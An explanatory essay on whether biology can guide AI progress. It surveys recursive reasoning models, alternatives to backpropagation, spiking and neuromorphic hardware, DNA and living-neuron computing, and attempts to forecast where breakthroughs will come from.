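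Wang and colleagues linked the outer loop to brain rhythms that regulate when learning happens. But ARC Prize points out that the loop closely resembles the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design that also applies the same layers repeatedly and decides when to stop. The most important part of HRM was therefore already available without the biology.

HRM is also less general than its score suggests. When it answers, it gets only the new grid and a label for the puzzle, not the example pairs, so it must have learned the rule for that label during training. According to *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), these labels take up 449 million adjustable numbers, on top of the network's 27 million. At 512 numbers per label, that is enough for about 876,000 rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered versions of the puzzles.

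### A smaller model without the biology

In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) in *Less is More*. She objected that HRM's biological arguments made it hard to tell which parts helped and why. She replaced HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network and described the two states without reference to the brain. One holds the current answer and the other holds working notes. The network updates the notes six times, then uses them to revise the answer.

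With 7 million weights plus the puzzle labels, TRM scored 44.6% on the first ARC-AGI test and 7.8% on the harder second one, where HRM had scored 5.0%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the TRM paper won first place among that year's papers. A system built around Grok 4, a large model, had already reached 79.6% on the first test. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found that a substantial part of TRM's score comes from solving many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote.

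Jolicoeur-Martineau ran her own ablations on very hard Sudoku puzzles, where HRM had solved 55.0%.

| Version of TRM | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Standard | 87.4% |
| Separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |

The shortcut in the last row, sending the error back only through each module's final update, was the most harmful feature in the table. Wang and colleagues had defended it partly because a brain could plausibly do the same.

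The drop with a single state seems to support HRM's basic division, but a newer design does without it. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, use one state whose parts change at different speeds:

s ← (1 − a) · s + a · f(s + x)

The formula leaves out a step that keeps the numbers in s at a standard size. The fastest parts have an a of 1, so they keep only the network's latest output. The slowest have an a of 1/49, so an output still has about 54% of its original influence 30 steps later. The program reads its answer only from the slower half. With the same data, number of weights and computation as a carefully tuned TRM, this version solved 3.8 percentage points more of the Sudoku puzzles and did equally well on mazes.

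This is the best evidence for HRM's biological account, because mixing speeds does seem to help. But Glass and colleagues attribute the benefit to protection against memorising. In their tests, a plain single-state network learned over 99% of its training puzzles but solved only 52–57% of new ones. They also trace the update rule to older engineering work on recurrent networks.

The idea of a slow planner directing a fast worker has held up less well. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that an ordinary transformer applied repeatedly solved slightly more Sudoku puzzles than HRM. They also replaced one module's state with the state from a different puzzle. In Sudoku, the slow module's state carried the developing solution. In mazes, the fast module carried the path for most of the run, and swapping its state ruined about half of the valid paths,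 so the two modules don't have fixed jobs. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compared shared modules with separate ones on five kinds of problem, keeping the number of weights equal, and neither was consistently better.

### The same idea in language models

In May 2026, HRM's makers applied it to text. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with a billion weights, trained for about $1,500, and reports that it competes with models that used 96 to 432 times as much computation. This is not a fair test of the design, because those models trained on different data. HRM-Text trained only on questions paired with answers, which resemble the tests, and larger language models wrote some of those pairs.

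The paper also has a better comparison, in which every version used the same amount of computation for training. The first column shows scores on a broad test of knowledge, and the second shows scores on school mathematics problems.

| Model | What it learns to predict | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Questions and answers | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| Transformer | Answers only | 47.7% | 69.8% |
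| Transformer that reads the question in both directions | Answers only | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| HRM that reads the question in both directions | Answers only | 60.7% | 84.5% |

HRM accounts for 9.5 of the 36 points gained in mathematics, and the two changes in training account for the rest. If HRM is added first, it accounts for 18 points instead. It helped in either case, but this comparison introduces repetition and the fast-slow division at the same time, so it doesn't separate their effects.

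Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*. They trained models with 730 million weights on 336 billion tokens. Every model applied the same middle layers eight times, but one version had a single state and the other had a fast and a slow state on HRM's schedule. The division raised scores by more than a point on three of ten tests and lowered them by more than a point on three others, including a 7-point loss on difficult mathematics. It lowered the average score by about half a point. Huang and colleagues trained each version only once, and their fast and slow states shared the same layers, so separate modules like those in HRM-Text might still do better. Still, their experiment is the closest thing to a fair test of the division in language models, and they found no consistent benefit.

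Biology motivated HRM's design and supplied a loose analogy for it. The resulting model was good and led others to better ones, but biology was a poor guide to which parts of the model mattered.

### Learning without backpropagation

Brains probably can't use backpropagation as computers do. It sends errors backwards through the same weights that carried signals forwards, but most synapses work in one direction. Researchers have therefore looked for learning rules in which each connection uses only information available nearby, and Etter (2025) reviews many of them in *The brain as a blueprint*. In feedback alignment, one of these rules, errors travel back through fixed random weights, and the forward weights gradually adapt to make those errors useful. The method works surprisingly well, which suggests that learning doesn't require matching weights in both directions. Etter still considers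 backpropagation the state of the art.

Predictive coding comes from a theory of the cortex in which each layer tries to predict the activity of the next. Take the earlier chain with an input of 2, weights of 0.5 and 3, and a right answer of 5. The program fixes the output at 5 and lets the hidden unit h settle where the total error is smallest:

½(h − 0.5 × 2)² + ½(5 − 3h)²

The minimum is at h = 1.6. The first weight predicted 1, so its error is 0.6, and the second now predicts 4.8, so its error is 0.2. Each weight then changes in proportion to the product of its own error and input. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.62 and 3.03, and the output rises from 3 to 3.76. Backpropagation had moved the weights in the same directions and raised the output to 3.74. The drawback is that a real network has to settle over many steps for every example.

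For years predictive coding worked only in small networks. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) confirmed that the standard version does badly as layers are added, and found changes that roughly closed the gap with backpropagation. In *μPC* (2025), Innocenti, Achour and Buckley trained networks of up to 128 layers, but on simple images. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (June 2026), Kerjan, Høier and Scellier trained a predictive coding network on full-size photographs for the first time. The right label was missing from their ten-layer network's top five guesses 13.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the same network trained by backpropagation. This is progress, and slightly better than the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, but ordinary networks had got below 4% by 2015.

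Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022. The network runs once on a good example, such as a picture of a 7 labelled "7", and once on a bad one, such as the same picture labelled "3". Each layer adjusts its own weights to be more active for good examples and less active for bad ones, so no error has to travel back through the network. Hinton found the algorithm somewhat slower than backpropagation and did not expect it to replace that method where power is plentiful.

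Later tests support him. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) compared the algorithm with a tuned baseline on small pictures of digits and clothes. Its accuracy was similar, but training took 4 to 13 times as long and used 3 to 10 times as much energy, a serious problem for a method meant to save energy. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (2025) applied a modified version to ImageNet. *The Price of Locality* (2026), which examines why forward-forward underperforms backpropagation, includes language models trained on up to 2.5 billion tokens, whereas Qwen3 was trained on more than 14,000 times as many.

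### Language models that spike

Real neurons communicate by brief pulses, or spikes. A unit in a spiking network adds up its inputs over time and sends a 1 when the total reaches a threshold. Otherwise it sends nothing. On suitable hardware, silent units use very little energy. But a threshold has no useful slope, which is the same problem that kept Widrow and Hoff from training two layers. Researchers usually get around this by substituting a smooth curve for the threshold when they calculate the errors.

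SpikeGPT, from 2023, had up to 216 million weights. In September 2025 a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced SpikingBrain, with versions of 7 billion and 76 billion weights. The group made the smaller version by converting an ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and training it on about 150 billion more tokens, rather than training a new model from scratch. The converted model recovered roughly 90% of the original's performance.

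The group also reported that the model started answering more than 100 times sooner when the input was 4 million tokens long. That speedup comes mostly from a form of attention that takes less computation and does not need spikes. Comparing the model with an ordinary one that uses the same attention would show what the spikes add. For now, SpikingBrain shows that a large language model can be converted to use spikes with some loss in performance. The conversion is useful only if the hardware saves enough energy to make up for that loss.

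### Memory at several speeds

Google researchers introduced Nested Learning in November 2025 to help models keep learning. They compared current language models, with their fixed weights, to people with amnesia who can't form new long-term memories. Their design, Hope, has a series of memory blocks that update at different rates. Fast blocks adapt to the current text and slow ones preserve older knowledge. The researchers relate this design to the brain's rhythms and its ability to rewire itself.

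The largest version had 1.3 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens. It averaged about 57% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with about 52% for a transformer of the same size. This comparison is a reasonable test of the whole design. But Titans, an earlier Google model with a memory that updates as it reads, scored just under 57%, so the additional speeds added little on these tests. They may matter more for long-term learning, which ordinary benchmarks don't measure.

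In May 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced its Continuous Thought Machine, which borrows a different feature of the brain, the timing of neurons' activity. Each unit has its own small network that reads the recent history of its inputs, and the program bases its answer on which units rise and fall together. To compare two units, it multiplies their activity at each moment and adds the results. If both units' activity over three moments is (1, −1, 1), the total is 3. If the second unit's activity is (−1, 1, −1) instead, the total is −3.

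The machine solved mazes better than an older type of recurrent network with a similar number of weights. On ImageNet, its top-ranked label was correct for about 72% of images, a rate ordinary networks had surpassed by 2015. Sakana said it wanted to share a new idea, not to set records. The results show that a network can use timing to solve problems, but not that timing gives it an advantage over a good modern design.

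### A child's worth of words

The BabyLM competition tests data efficiency directly. Since 2023, researchers have entered language models trained on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters, or on only 10 million. Much of the text is transcribed speech and children's books. The contest is fairer than most because all entrants have the same limit on data.

Many entrants in the 2023 BabyLM Challenge trained their models on simple sentences before complicated ones, an idea borrowed from childhood. The organisers concluded that this was largely unsuccessful, although a few entries improved modestly. Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel of the University of Oslo won in both 2023 and 2024 with ideas that did not come from studying children. Their 2023 entry, which won both main categories, was a transformer that learns how much each layer should take from each earlier layer.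 In 2024 they trained one model both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words.

The 2024 competition also had a category for models that learn from images as well as text, as children do. No entry in it beat the organisers' own baselines. The organisers found that entries that used more computation tended to do better. Many went through the same text over and over, which no child does, and in 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes.

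These results are evidence against particular ways of imitating childhood, but children may still learn in a better way. Simplified text is a crude substitute for a parent who responds to what a child says. But the best methods so far came from improving transformers.

### Where the evidence stops

Applying the same layers repeatedly has the strongest support of the ideas tested here. Brains have many recurrent connections, but loops are also one of the oldest tools in programming. In their largest experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a looped model with 8 billion weights and an ordinary one with 32 billion, using the same 500 billion tokens and the same amount of computation. The looped model scored higher on two of ten tests, tied on one and scored lower on seven, averaging about two points less. For the same computation, looping therefore saves a great deal of memory but produces a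 slightly worse model.

Hope, with 1.3 billion weights, is the largest of these brain-inspired designs to have beaten an ordinary transformer in a matched comparison. Leading models are probably hundreds of times larger, and many advantages seen in small models shrink or disappear as models grow. Leading models may already use some of these ideas, but their developers publish too little about the designs for outsiders to tell.

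## Could brain-like chips or living cells be the breakthrough?

The brain-inspired designs in the previous tests all ran as software on ordinary processors, but hardware can also borrow from biology. Engineers make neuromorphic chips from silicon, with circuits that imitate features of neurons. Other researchers compute with DNA or living neurons.

### Working only when a pulse arrives

Moving data between a computer's memory and its processor can take much more energy than the calculation itself. In 2014 the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz estimated that reading a number from main memory used about 640 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while multiplying two numbers used about 4.

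Neuromorphic chips have small memories next to many simple processing units, so most data travel only a short distance. The units communicate by brief pulses, and a unit does no work until a pulse reaches it. Engineers call this event-driven computing.

The saving depends on how many units are active. Suppose 1,000 units connect to 1,000 others through a million weights. A graphics processor normally does all million multiplications, even when most of the inputs are zero. If only 20 units fire, an event-driven chip needs just 20,000 additions. But each pulse is a separate message that has to reach the right address, so each operation costs more. If a is the active fraction and c is the relative cost of one operation, then

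event-driven energy / ordinary energy = a × c

If c is 5, an invented figure, the chip uses a tenth of the energy when 2% of the units are active. At 20% it has no advantage, and at 100% it uses five times as much.

Language models mostly multiply dense matrices, in which few numbers are zero. A data centre also serves many people at once, so a graphics processor can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them. Neuromorphic chips are therefore more likely to succeed in a sensor that waits for something to happen than in a data centre.

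### What Loihi 2 has achieved

Much of the recent evidence comes from Loihi 2, a research chip that Intel introduced in 2021. Its 128 cores can hold about a million neurons and 120 million connections. *Mainstream AI workloads too resource-hungry* (Pereira, 2024) describes Hala Point as Intel's largest neuromorphic computer. It combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven and draws up to 2,600 watts.

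A model with a trillion weights would need over 8,000 of these chips, or about seven Hala Points. One server with eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors can hold the same model at one byte per weight.

Several papers have compared Loihi 2 with Nvidia hardware. Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke (2026), in *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2*, used the chip to describe images as combinations of a few small patterns. *All On-Board* (2026) describes a program that used Q-learning to balance a pole on a moving cart. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) reports simulations of a worm's nervous system.

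| Task | Compared with | Energy used by Loihi 2 | Speed of Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | RTX A6000 graphics processor | 4 to 89 times less | 2 to 55 times slower |
| Balancing a pole | V100S graphics processor | About 1,000 times less | About 10 times faster |
| Simulating a worm's nervous system | Jetson, a small computer | About 950 to 2,200 times less | 514 to 1,211 times faster |

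The image test is the most informative because both machines ran the same algorithm for the same number of steps. When Kasenbacher and colleagues changed a setting to make fewer units active, Loihi 2 used 42% less energy in one configuration, while the graphics processor used slightly more. This is what the event-driven explanation predicts. The images from Loihi 2 were often less accurate, probably because it uses less precise numbers.

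The measurements include only the energy each machine used above its idle level, which favours a slow chip. In the slowest configuration in the table, Loihi 2 used 3.5 joules over 5.5 seconds, while the graphics processor used 15 joules in a tenth of a second. If Loihi 2 drew 3 watts when idle and the graphics processor drew 20, their total energy use would be about 20 joules and 17 joules respectively.

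The larger ratios are weaker evidence about AI. Balancing one pole leaves most of a graphics processor unused, and a cheap microcontroller would be harder to beat. In the worm test, the Jetson drew less than twice as much power as Loihi 2, so nearly all the energy saving came from finishing sooner. But the Jetson ran NEURON, a general-purpose simulator, so the test compared software as well as hardware. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reports a similar claim from Peking University, but that figure also concerns modelling brain structures, not running AI models.

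Tests on language models have shown smaller benefits. In 2025 Steven Abreu and his colleagues adapted a model with 370 million weights for Loihi 2. In preliminary results, the adapted model ran up to three times as fast as a transformer running on a small graphics processor and used half the energy.

### Less biology, better products

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Dhireesha Kudithipudi and her colleagues argued that neuromorphic systems have to become much larger, and that this will require shared software and tests as well as better chips. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) also list software and benchmarking among the main challenges, along with variation between supposedly identical devices.

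In *Nature Communications*, Dylan Muir and Sadique Sheik of the chip company SynSense were more optimistic about sales. They wrote that, after several false starts, developers can now train spiking networks with standard gradient methods, and digital circuits are replacing the analogue ones that behaved more like neurons. These changes make the technology easier to use but less like a brain.

IBM's experience also suggests that some biological features matter more than others. Its 2014 TrueNorth chip used spikes. Its successor, NorthPole, has no spikes but still puts memory beside the processing units. In 2023 IBM reported that NorthPole recognised images with about 25 times the energy efficiency of a graphics processor using comparable manufacturing technology. Engineers would have wanted to shorten the distance between memory and processor even if they had never studied a brain.

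Larger promised gains are still targets. Duke University's *DOE-Funded Brain-Inspired Hardware to Enable Futuristic Robotic Systems* (2026) announces a project to run a robot's billion-weight AI model on neuromorphic hardware. The team hopes to cut energy use to a hundredth and delays to a tenth, but the first grant lasts only nine months and the university has not reported any results.

### Seven cities in a test tube

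In 1994 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman used DNA to solve a small puzzle. A map had seven cities joined by 14 one-way roads, and he had to find a route from a given start to a given end that visited every city exactly once.

1. He gave each city a random sequence of 20 DNA letters. The strand for a road combined the last ten letters of the city it left with the first ten of the city it entered. Roads at the start or end of the route used that city's whole sequence.
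2. He mixed trillions of copies of each road with strands complementary to the cities. These held the ends of connecting roads together, and an enzyme joined them into random routes.
3. He made many copies of the routes that began and ended in the right cities.
4. He sorted the DNA by length and kept strands of 140 letters, which is seven cities times 20.
5. For each city in turn, he used magnetic beads with a matching sequence to pull out the strands that contained it, and discarded the rest.
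6. He checked whether any DNA remained. It did, so a valid route existed.

The work took seven days, though a person could solve the puzzle on paper in a few minutes. It still excited computer scientists because the molecules had formed a huge number of routes at once. Adleman estimated that DNA could in principle perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10⁹ for the supercomputers of the time.

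But the method needs at least one molecule for every route it might have to check. Suppose each city has three roads leading out. There are then 3ⁿ⁻¹ routes through n cities, counting those that repeat a city. Each route takes 20n pairs of DNA letters, and a pair weighs about 1.08 × 10⁻²¹ grams, so

mass = 3ⁿ⁻¹ × 20n × 1.08 × 10⁻²¹ grams

| Cities | Possible routes | DNA for one copy of each |
|---|---|---|
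| 40 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.5 grams |
| 50 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 260 kilograms |
| 60 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 18,000 tonnes |

An ordinary program can avoid this growth on many maps because it can rule out whole groups of routes without listing them. In 2006 researchers used such a program on a related problem and found the shortest tour of 85,900 points. The problems solved with DNA were much smaller. In 2002 Adleman's group used it to solve a logic puzzle with about a million possible answers, few enough for an ordinary computer of the time to check almost instantly.

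### Circuits and archives made of DNA

Researchers have found better uses for DNA than brute-force search. In a DNA circuit, an incoming strand binds to a matching one and pushes off the strand already there. The freed strand can then trigger the next reaction. In 2011 Lulu Qian and Erik Winfree used these reactions to calculate the square roots of four-bit numbers. The calculation took hours, but in 2019 another group's design cut that to about 25 minutes. In 2025 Kevin Cherry and Qian reported a DNA neural network that learned to classify simple patterns from examples.

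An electronic chip is billions of times faster than a computer built from living cells, but it can't easily operate inside a cell. *Biocomputation*, an article on computing with living cells, argues that cellular computers are unlikely to beat silicon at mathematics. They may be useful where electronics don't work well, such as detecting a harmful combination of pollutants inside an ecosystem. A fairly large logic function in a cell uses six to eight genes, and the bacterium *E. coli* has more than 4,000, so there may be room for more complicated programs.

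DNA can also store data compactly. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski demonstrated a method that could fit 215 million gigabytes into a gram of DNA. They paid about $7,000 to write two megabytes and $2,000 to read them back. Prices have fallen since, but magnetic tape costs around $5 per terabyte. In 2019 Microsoft and the University of Washington built a machine that wrote and read DNA automatically, but it took 21 hours to store and retrieve the word "hello". Companies have begun to sell DNA storage, which makes most sense for archives that people want to keep for centuries and rarely read.

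### Pong in a dish

In 2022 Brett Kagan and his colleagues at Cortical Labs, an Australian start-up, connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The cells grew on a chip covered with electrodes. Some electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that depended on the ball's position, and a program moved the paddle according to the cells' activity in other areas.

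The cells received a short, regular signal when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of random stimulation when it missed. The idea came from co-author Karl Friston, a neuroscientist whose theory holds that brains act to make their inputs more predictable. Over 20 minutes the rallies got longer, while cultures that received no feedback did not improve in the same way. The trained cells still averaged fewer than two hits per rally.

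The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience". Kagan's group meant that the neurons adapted in response to sensory input, but most people understand sentience to mean having feelings or experiences. In 2023 Fuat Balcı and other neuroscientists objected in the same journal that the experiment did not show sentience or intelligence. They disputed the group's interpretation of the result but didn't rule out that the cells had adapted.

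### A computer with a life-support system

Cortical Labs now sells the CL1, a box that keeps neurons alive on a chip and lets customers program how the neurons are stimulated. It costs $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*. The company's website advertises neurons that need "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks", but the published tests support only part of this claim.

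The best evidence on training data comes from *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cortical Labs and Honda. Neurons steered a simulated agent around a six-by-six grid to find food. The signal they received depended on whether the smell of food was strongest on the left, straight ahead, or on the right or behind, and the agent could turn left, turn right or move forward. The researchers tried about 1,300 ways of stimulating 26 cultures, for a total of more than 4,000 hours.

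With the best settings and 150 moves of practice, the neurons scored 18% to 25% higher than a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by Q-learning. The DQN needed at least four times as many rounds to match them. The researchers tuned the DQN by trying about 9,500 settings.

But the task has only three possible signals and three actions, so a program could learn it with a table of nine numbers instead of a neural network. Zhou and colleagues left out such tables and simple rules because they don't capture the complexity of learning in neural networks, although an engineer who only wanted to find the food would start with them.

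The neurons seem to have learned. With the best 1% of settings, the action matched the smell 39% of the time in the first round and 53% in the fifth. Guessing would give 33%. With the best 10% of settings, the match rate rose from 35% to 42%. Dishes without cells barely improved. The researchers had picked these settings for their good results, so some of the improvement is probably luck, although they also saw learning when they tried the settings on other cultures.

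The claim about energy is weaker. A typical CL1 drew 22.7 watts, slightly more than a human brain uses, to support about a hundred-thousandth as many neurons. Most of that power presumably runs the pumps, heating and electronics, but the cells can't work without them. Zhou and colleagues point out that a workstation with a graphics processor may use around 600 watts. But the workstation can do vastly more than a CL1. Their DQN has only eight hidden units, so a microcontroller that uses well under a watt could run it.

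An outside test shows how limited the cells still are. For *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026), Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues rented a CL1 over the internet and had one culture distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They shrank each image to 16 pixels to match the electrodes they used. A conventional program, trained on the cells' earlier responses, translated the cells' activity into an answer.

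The best session reached 95.6% accuracy, but it was one of 55 that encoded the images the same way. A simple program can tell full-size 0s from 1s more than 99% of the time. With four kinds of symbol, accuracy fell to 50.6%, and a session of 1,000 symbols took three hours, followed by three hours of rest. With most of the other methods tested, accuracy fell once the cells received feedback meant to help them learn.

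### Fifteen dishes at once

In October 2026 Cortical Labs linked 15 of its CL1 biological computers into a system it calls HIVE (Thompson, 2026, *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI*). *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* (Edwards, 2026) gives the company's figures for a grid navigation task. A deep Q-network (DQN) got about 32% of the maximum score, the best single CL1 got 40%, and a group of CL1s that chose moves together got about 70%. Dividing the work between specialised groups raised this to about 80%.

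The comparison is between a group of cultures and one small DQN. In the earlier study with Honda, a DQN reached about 75% when the researchers gave it up to 200 times as much practice. The company also says that linking seven units raised symbol-recognition accuracy from about 80% to 99%. If seven units are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right about 97% of the time. Most of the improvement could therefore come from averaging out errors, without any cooperation between the neurons.

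Other demonstrations are also at an early stage. *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026) reports that researchers used small balls of human brain tissue to classify Braille characters, with up to 83% accuracy when they combined several. Cortical Labs has used neurons to direct a robot dog to a target, but the technology is not yet particularly fast or efficient, according to *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026). *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (IO+, 2026) describes a rack in Singapore with 16 million neurons, about 20 times as many as played Pong. A mouse's brain has about 70 million.

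Takahashi (2026) reports in *The Biological Computing Co. teams up with AWS* that the founders of the Biological Computing Company study how neurons in a dish process information to find algorithms for ordinary software, rather than running programs on the neurons. They say this software makes video generation five times faster without losing quality. Amazon's cloud business has agreed to a partnership with the company.

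The speedup is still a company claim. Engineers already have ways to make video generators several times faster, such as training them to use fewer steps. A convincing test would compare the new software with those methods on the same model and hardware, and show that the neurons contributed something engineers would not have tried anyway. If the software passed, the company would have borrowed a specific mechanism from living cells, and customers could use it without any cells.

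### Why better materials lose

| Route | Maturity | Best measured advantage | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic chips | Research systems and a few products | 4 to 89 times less energy above idle than a graphics processor, but slower | Calculations in which few units are active |
| DNA circuits | Laboratory experiments | None in speed, but they can react directly to molecules | Inside cells and fluids |
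| DNA storage | Early commercial services | Far more data per gram than tape | Archives that people rarely read |
| Living neurons | A product for researchers | At least four times less practice than a small DQN | One simple navigation task |

An advantage in the laboratory may not be enough to replace an established technology. Electrons move about six times as easily through gallium arsenide as through silicon, and in the 1980s the supercomputer designer Seymour Cray chose it for his next machine. But manufacturers could make larger, cheaper silicon wafers with fewer defects, and they kept shrinking silicon circuits. Cray's company went bankrupt in 1995. Gallium arsenide remained in use in radio chips and lasers, where its properties matter more.

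A newcomer has to beat the silicon of the year it reaches the market. Epoch AI estimates that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, silicon makes up a tenfold disadvantage in

ln 10 / ln 1.4 ≈ 7 years

New hardware also usually speeds up only part of a job. If it handles a fraction p of the work with s times less energy, the saving on the whole job is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

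A chip that uses 100 times less energy on half the work therefore only halves the total.

Software adds to the advantage of established hardware. Nvidia released its CUDA programming tools in 2007, and AI researchers have written and tuned programs for its graphics processors ever since. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines, not because it is better. The transformer did well partly because it suits graphics processors. Spiking networks might have done better if researchers had spent as much time and money on hardware for them, but nobody can test that.

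Established manufacturers can also adopt a rival's best ideas. Since 2020, Nvidia's AI chips have been able to skip some multiplications by zero, and they have fast memory stacked close to the processor. If sparse activity proves important, most people may use it on a graphics processor.

Graphics processors show that a newcomer can succeed, since they took over AI work from ordinary processors after the video game industry had already paid for their factories. Neuromorphic technology may have a similar opportunity in sensors. Each pixel in an event camera reports only changes in brightness, an idea from the "silicon retina" that Misha Mahowald and Carver Mead built in the late 1980s. Companies already sell these cameras for tracking fast movement, and a larger market for them could help pay for chips that process pulses.

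## Can the source of the next big idea be predicted?

Investors in neuromorphic chips and living neurons are betting on where a breakthrough will come from. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that nobody can predict new knowledge by scientific methods. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, the course of history is unpredictable too.

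In Popper's proof, a person or a computer tries to work out today a result that it will reach next year. If it succeeds, it has the result today, so it has made a discovery instead of predicting one. If the calculation takes a year, the prediction arrives too late. He thought the same was true of a whole society of predictors who share their results.

Alasdair MacIntyre gave a simpler example in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub. The friend replies that nobody is going to invent the wheel now, because the forecaster has just invented it by describing it.

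Both arguments are about predicting the content of an idea, and they don't rule out predicting which field it will come from. In the 1940s the microbiologist Selman Waksman expected soil microbes to be a good source of antibiotics. He could not have described streptomycin before his laboratory found it in 1943, but he knew where to look, and drug companies found many more antibiotics the same way. Popper himself accepted some predictions about society, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under certain conditions.

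MacIntyre's point still has some force, because fields themselves have to be invented. Nobody in 1940 could have named AI research as a likely source of breakthroughs, since the field did not exist, yet it later produced attention, the transformer and scaling laws.

### Ideas that seem to have been due

Some ideas look almost inevitable, because several people have them at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They argued that an invention depends on what a culture already has. Once people have boats and steam engines, for example, somebody is likely to build a steamboat.

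In 1961 Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases that he had studied with Elinor Barber. He went further than Ogburn and Thomas, suggesting that most discoveries would have more than one discoverer if researchers didn't drop a project when someone else published first.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a less dramatic explanation. Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. If μ is the average number of people per apple, the chance that exactly k people reach for the same apple is approximately

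P(k) = μᵏ · e^(−μ) / k!

Here μ is 1. The results are close to Merton's figures for small groups:

| People who reach for the same apple | Apples expected | Merton's discoveries with that many discoverers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

Price chose 1,000 apples because that number fits, so the match is not strong evidence for his model. But the model shows that simultaneous discoveries don't have to be inevitable. They would also occur if many researchers picked at random from a limited number of available ideas, and more than a third of those ideas would then go undiscovered. The last row suggests that some ideas are easier to reach than others.

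Even if an idea is due, it may not have one predictable source. Backpropagation was about as due as an idea can be, but engineers planning flight paths, a student worried about rounding errors and psychologists modelling the mind all found it. Being due also doesn't determine exactly when an idea will be found. In about a third of Merton's cases, the first and last discoveries were ten years or more apart.

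### What statistical methods can forecast

Researchers have had some success in forecasting narrower things than breakthroughs.

| Researchers | What they tried to forecast | How far ahead | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario Krenn and colleagues, 2023 | Which AI concepts will appear together for the first time | One to five years | The best method ranked a pair that did above one that didn't about nine times in ten | Five in ten by guessing |
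| Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, 2016 | When scientists publish their most cited paper | Over a career | Any paper in the sequence was equally likely | The same papers in random order |
| George Santangelo and colleagues | Breakthroughs in biomedicine | More than five years on average | An early pattern in which papers are cited together | The date the discovery was announced |
| Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues, 2024 | Which of two neuroscience abstracts gives the real result | Not at all: the experiments were finished | 81% correct | 63% for neuroscientists, 50% by guessing |
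| Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2025 | Which of two AI methods scored better | Not at all: the tests were finished | 77% correct | 50% by guessing |

Krenn's group built a network of about 64,000 concepts from the titles and abstracts of AI papers, and joined two concepts whenever they appeared in the same paper. Several teams then tried to predict which links would form next. The most successful methods used measurements people had chosen by hand, such as how many neighbours two concepts share.

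A program that is right nine times in ten can still be wrong about most of the links it predicts, because new links are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million unconnected pairs will soon be joined, and that a program finds 800 of them but also wrongly selects a tenth of the pairs that will stay unconnected. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 100,700 pairs it selects will be right. The method also can't predict a link to a concept that nobody has thought of yet, which is the case MacIntyre had in mind. In 2024 Xuemei Gu and Krenn extended the approach to predict which new pairs would lead to highly cited work, but those pairs also consisted of existing concepts.

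Sinatra's group found that a physicist's most cited paper could be the first, the last or any in between. With 50 papers, each has a 2% chance of being the best. Their model treats a paper's citations as the product of two numbers:

citations = Q × p

In one model of scientific careers, a paper's success depends on luck and on the scientist's ability to turn an idea into a widely cited paper. This ability stays fairly constant throughout a career, and researchers can estimate it from someone's early papers, so they can partly predict who will write successful papers but not when. If fields behave like people in this way, biology's chances of supplying the next breakthrough depend heavily on how many of its ideas people try in computing.

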